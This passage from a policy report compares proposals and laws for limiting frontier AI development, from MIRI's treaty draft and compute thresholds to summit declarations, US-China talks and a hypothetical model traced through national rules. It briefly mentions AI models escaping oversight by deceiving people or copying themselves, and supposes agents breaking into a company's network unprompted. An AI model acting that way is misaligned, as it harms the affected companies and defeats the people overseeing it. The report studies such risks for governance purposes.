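All of these limits except the construction ban depend on knowing what happens inside data centres. Most proposals for checking start with the chips, because only a few companies can make advanced ones. A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the number of chips with the registry. They could also check how much power the machines draw and how they are connected, because a large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions mostly doesn't.

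The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has written a treaty around this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers can make it safe. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt it soon. The United States and China would lead the coalition of members, whose duties would include the following:

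1. **Gathering the chips.** Members move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where an international technical body can monitor it. The body also monitors the factories that make new chips.
2. **Limiting training.** Members ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance.
3. **Checking use.** Monitors verify that the chips in declared facilities are doing permitted work, such as running existing models.
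4. **Restricting research.** Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

The training limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have been more than three times the limit. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring, sixteen H100s, would need two years at full theoretical speed to reach the limit, so someone breaking the law could do little with one cluster.

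The fourth duty is needed because a fixed cap weakens as training methods improve. If k stayed at 3, then after three years a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP model with 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which the same 16 chips could perform in 27 days. The treaty would have to either lower its thresholds until they covered ordinary computers or stop people from discovering better training methods. MIRI's draft allows the thresholds to change but relies heavily on stopping the research. That makes the treaty more coherent than a simple cap, but it also restricts what scientists may study and publish.

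Research is also the hardest part of AI development to verify. A better training method can fit on a page of text, and a researcher can test a first version on a few chips. When AI agents do the research, the chips are busy answering requests, which looks much the same to an inspector as serving customers. The useful evidence is in the company's records, which can show what the agents worked on, how many experiments they started and who reviewed the results. To get this evidence, inspectors have to interview staff, read logs and protect whistleblowers, and the company will reasonably worry about its trade secrets.

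Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office says the bill would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, track how well AI systems do AI research. CAISI could also ask developers to estimate how much development work they complete without human review, and to explain their methods. The bill would not limit AI development, and it relies on testing agreements that companies sign voluntarily. But a government that wanted to restrict self-improvement would first need those figures to decide where to set the limit and to tell whether companies were near it.

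### Objections to a legal limit

Critics of a national limit say it would push development abroad. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

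American companies would find it difficult to move abroad because they would need new data centres, power and thousands of chips, and the US government can block chip exports. The data centre bill would restrict those exports to countries without comparable protections, and the Sanders and Casar bill would ban funding as well as development. These measures would do much less to limit Chinese developers, who already have their own laboratories and are only months behind. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause, but strong against a permanent ban that other countries don't share. Sanders seems to recognise this in both bills, since the second would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

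A pause could also lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose developers can normally quadruple their training compute each year, roughly the trend Epoch AI found up to 2024, and k, the yearly gain from better methods, is 3. Progress is then equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute every year. If chips and methods kept improving during a two-year pause, the first developer to restart could make a 144-fold jump in effective compute in a single run, and nobody would have experience with the models in between.

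The calculation probably overstates the jump, because researchers need large experiments to find out which new methods work. The new model would also be no more capable than the one the developer would otherwise have had on that date. Society would lose the chance to learn gradually, but a government could recover much of that by lifting the limit in stages. Four increases of about 3.5-fold each would cover the full 144-fold increase, with time for tests after each one. The government would have to resist companies that wanted to skip a stage, which might be difficult after two years of waiting.

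A limit would also give whoever enforces it a great deal of power. An agency that decides who may train a frontier model could favour the president's friends, and established companies would learn to deal with it sooner than new ones. An international body that knows the location of every large cluster would have even more power. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Supporters can reply that a handful of companies already make these decisions without any public vote. That is true and supports public control, but it doesn't show that a particular agency would use its control well. A uniform cap is safer in this respect than a licence because it leaves officials less discretion. Published rules, appeals to a court and an expiry date would make either safer.

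The objection about definitions is the most damaging to the bills as written. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and "could lead to" superintelligence may well be too vague. A compute threshold avoids this problem, but it is becoming a worse measure of danger. Congress could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must submit to tests, and let an agency write and update detailed definitions of the dangerous abilities. Prison sentences could then apply to hiding a training run or lying to an inspector, which are much easier to define than superintelligence.

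## What have governments agreed with one another?

Since 2023 governments have signed several declarations on AI safety, set up a scientific panel at the United Nations and opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. The United States and China have also started their own dialogue. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Only the treaty can legally bind a government, and it largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use.

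### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together while each wrote its own policies. The declaration has no legal force and sets no duties for developers. Its main value was that the United States and China accepted the same description of the danger. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing models before release.

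At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration supporting cooperation between their AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to discuss proposals at the following summit, in Paris. Their examples included a model that helps people obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China did not sign, and the ministers' statement was not binding either.

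The companies' promise at Seoul was stronger. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This conditional limit on development is the closest any summit has come to producing a pacing commitment. But it came from companies, and each could choose its own thresholds and decide whether its model had reached them. They had to consider governments' views only "as appropriate".

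The governments never produced common thresholds. The Paris summit had a different agenda, and governments did not return to the task at the New Delhi summit a year later. That left the companies' own frameworks, which vary greatly in quality. Several companies have since weakened theirs.

### Who refused to sign in Paris, and why

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about sixty countries and international organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They promised to cooperate on matters such as access to AI, its effect on jobs and its energy use. They did little more on frontier safety than note the voluntary commitments from Seoul.

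The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Governments can refuse for such different reasons that a refusal alone is poor evidence of what they want.

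Both countries joined the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as did China and more than 80 others. The declaration is mostly about spreading AI's benefits, and everything in it is voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation and told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios, 2026). He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He offered those countries American chips and models, with new programmes to help pay for them.

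Kratsios also welcomed the change in the summits' names, from safety to action to impact, though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic. What companies promised in New Delhi suggests that the change was real. Leading developers said they would share anonymised data on how people use AI and test their models in more languages. These measures are worthwhile, but they would not stop a company from building a dangerous model.

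### The treaty and its exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed it, but China has not. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain about violations. Signing alone does not bind a country, and the United States has not ratified the convention.

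The article of the convention that comes closest to a halt requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on particular uses of AI. A government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. The article also covers only uses, such as a form of surveillance, and not the training of more capable models. The convention excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security work, and mostly doesn't apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use. Most of the dangers that led to calls for a slowdown in 2026 arose in that kind of research.

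### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year but may not prescribe policy. Governments and others discuss that evidence at the dialogue, starting in Geneva in July 2026. Both are limited to non-military AI and have no power to bind countries or companies.

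Even so, the United States opposed the panel. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Kratsios complained the same month that the UN dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The panel only writes reports, but the administration seems to fear that shared findings would become the basis for shared rules, which is roughly what the panel's supporters hope for.

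### How the US–China talks began

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the meeting followed an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi six months earlier. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the talks' results modest. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement.

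Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced a government dialogue on AI before the White House formally did, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Expectations for the dialogue were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

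The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Including AI in the trade talks gives it regular attention from senior officials, but either government could also try to trade a safety measure for concessions on tariffs or farm exports.

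### Comparing the two governments' accounts

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the incident channel, and the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The governments published no joint text on AI after either meeting, so the only way to know what they agreed is to compare what each has said.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | A channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange of views "by November 2026" | A channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
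| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Official statements still use "AI" |
| Guardrails, Shenzhen | Trump said both leaders thought at least minimum guardrails would be good | No mention of guardrails; Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |

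The two accounts of the channel, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the Chinese version. The White House made the claim about the name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the term "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks, while Xi talks about artificial intelligence.

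### What the incident channel can do

The channel is meant to let each government warn the other quickly about a serious incident. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing might suspect an attack by the US government. A prompt message from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating. In a November speech, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

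The governments have published little about how the channel works. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Each side could therefore decide that an incident was too small to report.

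A government also can't pass on a warning about something it doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records. No federal law requires a developer to report such an incident to the US government, so the channel could go unused during the kind of emergency it exists for. Requiring developers to report incidents to the US government would probably improve the channel more than any further agreement with China.

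Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue does not commit either side to slowing development.

Beijing treats its AI talks with Washington as a supplement to the UN process. On 28 September a reporter asked whether China had moved towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and alerts. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to the Russian outlet Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

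### "Minimum guardrails"

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC after the Shenzhen meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Nobody can check whether a country has kept to a guardrail its leaders haven't defined, so this is a statement of position, though some headlines called it an agreement.

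The omission from the Chinese account suggests that China didn't think it had made a commitment, since a government that did would probably have mentioned it. But the omission doesn't prove that Xi disagreed. Accounts of such meetings are short and selective, and his call to guard against AI risks is compatible with some kind of guardrail.

On the same day, Trump said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Unlike the Trump administration, China accepts international rules in principle. The two governments differ less on pace, because Xi asked for coordination on safety and did not propose that either country slow down.

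### Humans in military decisions

Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview the day after the summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different rules, since a drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first but might not break the second if commanders had approved the larger operation.

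The word "involved" is just as unclear, because it could mean approving every strike or only switching the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower and much firmer, because it covered one rare decision and both governments confirmed it.

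If the two armies followed Bessent's rule, a software error would be less likely to start a war. But the rule would restrict only how they use AI. Either country could still develop more capable military models as quickly as before, as long as a person remained involved in using them.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of experts is working out elements of a possible agreement, and its mandate leaves open whether the agreement will be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

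The talks also cover only weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Rules on such weapons would not apply to a company's AI agents that broke into computers during a test, or to training a general-purpose model, even if the company later sold the model to an army.

### Why a promise about pace is hard to give

Governments risk little by keeping the agreements made so far. If China never used the incident channel, the United States would miss some warnings but would be no worse off than before the channel existed. A country that kept a promise to slow down, however, could lose its lead if its rival secretly cheated. Each government would want inspections before it agreed to slow down, and neither has accepted any.

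Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard that would have little reason to think Washington wanted both countries to slow down equally. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims. It also criticises China for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

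Both leaders would also struggle to carry out such a promise. Trump can control exports and negotiate with companies, but no statute lets him cap an American company's training runs. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a later president could abandon a less formal agreement, much as Trump revoked Biden's order. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on releases or negotiating with other countries about the risks. China has a similar problem, with responsibilities divided among regulators, ministries, the security services and the army.

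The two governments would also have to agree on what to slow. Washington and Beijing have not published a shared definition of a frontier model, and they use different names for the technology. The exchange on testing methods that Bessent described could help. If both countries ran the same test for, say, a model's ability to copy itself to outside computers, the result could serve as a trigger for a conditional limit, even if the governments were not yet willing to adopt one.

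Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce are already unresolved issues for that meeting.

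## How do the national approaches compare for one new model?

A large American company could train a new frontier model without any government's permission, and only China would require official acceptance before the company could offer the model to the public. The company's other duties would come mainly from the European Union and California. This section follows a hypothetical model from planning to an accident to show when each set of rules starts and stops applying.

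The model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The model's developer is based in California, earns $20 billion a year and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its staff use the finished model for three months before the company launches it worldwide as a closed chatbot, including in mainland China, where the leading American developers have generally not offered theirs. The comparison uses the rules as of early December 2026, plus the New York and Illinois laws that start on 1 January 2027.

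### Before and during training

The European Commission hears about the model first. The company must notify it within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP. In practice, that means notifying it while planning the run. On 10,000 H100 chips at full theoretical speed, training would take about 25 weeks and pass 10^25 FLOP after 12 days. Under the Code, the company also writes a safety framework, runs lighter evaluations during training and protects the model's parameters from theft.

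California's SB 53 also applies early, covering developers who have begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP as well as those who have finished (METR, 2026). Because this company earned more than $500 million the year before, it must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The US federal government requires nothing at this stage, though a company that signed September's White House accord has promised internal controls and outside audits. Britain, South Korea and Japan require nothing either. China doesn't regulate the training run itself, but to meet the filing standard, a company that plans to launch there needs to check samples of its data sources as it collects them. None of the six has AI rules that let an official refuse or halt the run.

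### Three months inside the company

Three months is not unusually long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

California has the clearest rule on this period. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. If staff began using the model the day after the company submitted a summary, the next one would be due around the time of the public launch.

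*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies further weaknesses. California receives a summary without the underlying test data, and nobody independently verifies it. The law uses "extensively" to describe the internal use that matters, but doesn't define the word. Companies adjust internal models continuously and often run versions with fewer safeguards, so a description may be out of date when it arrives.

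It is an open question, as Pistillo writes, whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use. The Act covers a company's own use of an AI system in the Union, but a model is only one part of a system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that staff use a model through a system with tools and permissions, and that a recital then treats the model as placed on the market. The argument is reasonable, but it is strongest if some of those staff are in Europe.

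South Korea's duties begin when a business offers an AI product or service, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, so they probably don't cover internal use. China, Britain and Japan have no rule for internal use, and neither does US federal law. But the US government is the only one of these governments known to have interrupted a company's internal use of a frontier model, which it did through June's export order against Anthropic.

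### Release

In China the company assesses the service's security, files the results and waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to accept them.

If the model does well enough on the classified hacking test, the US federal government would ask for access up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan had a 90-day review. The Commerce Department could also try to repeat its June order.

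California, New York and Illinois require a report on the model's risk assessments by the day of release. New York's law also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois comes closest to requiring permission, because a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it operates a frontier model in the state. But METR gives the penalty for operating without one as $1,000 a day, which adds up to $365,000 a year, or about 0.002% of this company's revenue. From 2028 Illinois will also require an annual outside audit of whether the company followed the required procedures, but not of whether its models are safe.

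The company must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code also normally calls for outside evaluators, and METR notes that the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model. Both that period and the American 30 days would fit inside the three months of internal use, so a well-organised company need not delay its launch for either.

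South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). If the model also meets the law's other conditions, the company assesses the model's risks, sends the results to the science ministry and appoints a local representative. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test the model if the company agrees, and Japan requires no check.

### After an incident

Suppose that two months after release, agents running on the model break into a logistics company's network and copy its files without being told to, but nobody is hurt.

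The EU's Code gives the company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Commission could then restrict the model or order a recall. California would probably not require a report, since nobody was hurt. If the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. No US federal law requires a report, though the Federal Trade Commission could investigate what the company told consumers about safety.

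The CAC could order the company to fix the fault and then suspend the service. South Korea's ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines during the law's first year, except for serious harm such as loss of life or a violation of human rights. A theft of business files might not count as serious harm. Japan would investigate if the break-in had infringed people's rights, and could publish its findings. Britain will have no AI law to apply unless Parliament passes the pending cyber bill with its AI amendment.

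| | Binding force | Threshold | Checks before release | Reach over internal use | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty | Stated position on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Voluntary framework | Classified hacking test | Government access for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | No duty; an export order can exclude foreign staff | Commerce Department, through export controls | None for declining | Opposes slowing down |
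| US, states | Binding in California; in New York and Illinois from January | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developer's own assessment, published by release | Risk summaries every three months in California | None in the frontier laws | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | No official position |
| EU | Binding | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developer's tests and report; usually outside evaluators under the Code | Disputed | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Considers existing rules adequate for rogue agents; no limit on pace |
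| China | Binding for public services | Ability to influence public opinion | Security assessment and filing | None | CAC can hold up a launch or suspend a service | Suspension, under the generative AI rules | Innovation first, with AI under human control |
| Britain | None | None | AISI tests, if the company agrees | None | None | None | Wants common international standards before a national law |
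| South Korea | Binding | 10^26 FLOP plus other conditions | Developer's risk assessment, sent to the ministry | Probably none | Ministry can order a violation to stop | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Wants to be a top-three AI power |
| Japan | Law without penalties | None | None | None | None | None | Wants to be the easiest place to develop AI |

### A smaller model

If the company trained the same model on 10 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, the run would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would no longer have to produce the reports that California, New York and Illinois require for a new frontier model, or meet South Korea's safety duties. If it had trained a larger model before, California would still treat it as a frontier developer and require a published framework.

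The duties under EU law would stay the same, because the model's compute would still be three times the EU threshold. Nothing would change under China's filing rule or the American hacking test either, because neither depends on compute.

Many models fall in this range. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a list compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, the list had three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures are estimates, since developers publish little about their training runs, and newer models may well be larger. By this count, the EU's threshold covered about six times as many models as California's.

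### Weights anyone can download

If the company published the model's weights, the federal government would not request early access, because its framework reportedly excludes open models. American export rules also generally exempt published technology, so an order like the one in June would achieve little once the weights were public.

The state laws would still require reports, and the full European duties would still apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* reproduces the passage of the AI Act that lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market. The Act exempts some open models from part of the paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. China's filing rule covers services, so it might not apply to publishing the weights alone. In South Korea, much would depend on whether a free download counts as offering AI.

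The bigger loss is that the Commission could no longer stop the model, because its orders would not affect copies people had already made.

### A model that never leaves the company

If the company kept the model for its own research, the Chinese, South Korean and federal steps would not apply, because each depends on the model being offered or released. The EU's duties might not apply either, unless the Commission won its argument that they cover internal use.

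California's law would then apply most clearly to the company. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the duty to report on internal use doesn't depend on a launch. The company would still have to submit summaries every three months and follow its framework, but it would no longer publish a report on the model. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, or 0.005% of the company's revenue, and the law gives nobody the power to shut the model down. Although California's law is much weaker than the EU's, the state would know more than the EU about the model that worries people most.

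### What indices of national policy measure

This is hard to see in the published rankings, which mostly measure other things. The CAIDP AI Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, rewards commitments to human rights and international cooperation. A presentation by the centre's founder, Marc Rotenberg, puts Britain in the index's top tier for having a safety institute, hosting a summit and signing the Council of Europe's treaty. These are real achievements, but Britain places no obligations on the invented company at any stage.

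*China emerges as leader in AI development and governance* reports that the first edition of the AGILE Index, developed by researchers linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the United States just over 70 points and China 68.5. Readers can learn little from these close scores about what either country requires of a developer, because the two countries' rules have so little in common.

CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* describes an index of how well placed 195 governments are to adopt and govern AI. The index takes account of each country's technology sector and data infrastructure, so a rich country can score well without placing any duty on developers. Counting laws has a different problem, because it gives Japan's act, which has no penalties, the same weight as the EU's AI Act.

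The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries with 38 indicators, some of which are based on evidence that governments carry out their policies. The EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports an average score of about 35 out of 100, and evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active. An index that gave full credit for every active framework would therefore credit almost half of them without evidence of implementation. But missing evidence doesn't prove that a government did nothing, especially in countries that publish little.

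Scholars have also tried to compare the rules themselves more carefully. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a taxonomy that begins by defining what counts as AI regulation. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) assess all of a government's official AI documents together and tie each score to a particular provision. They score a rule's detail separately from its legal force. Singapore, for example, can score well for describing a practice thoroughly and get a separate score for whether the practice is mandatory. Scoring the two separately would keep readers from mistaking good guidance for law, but Prabhakar and colleagues say their method doesn't measure enforcement.

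CSIS's study is the most useful for frontier models. It compares nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU Code and the companies' Seoul commitments, and finds that they largely agree on four measures: a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It attributes the similarity to the same experts and companies advising on many of them. This company could therefore reuse much of its paperwork. The agreement doesn't extend to stopping a model, since the newer state bills all leave out the shutdown provision that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

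The June export order also doesn't fit easily into a comparison of AI laws, because it came from a different body of law. CSIS mentions the order but doesn't include it among its nine frameworks.
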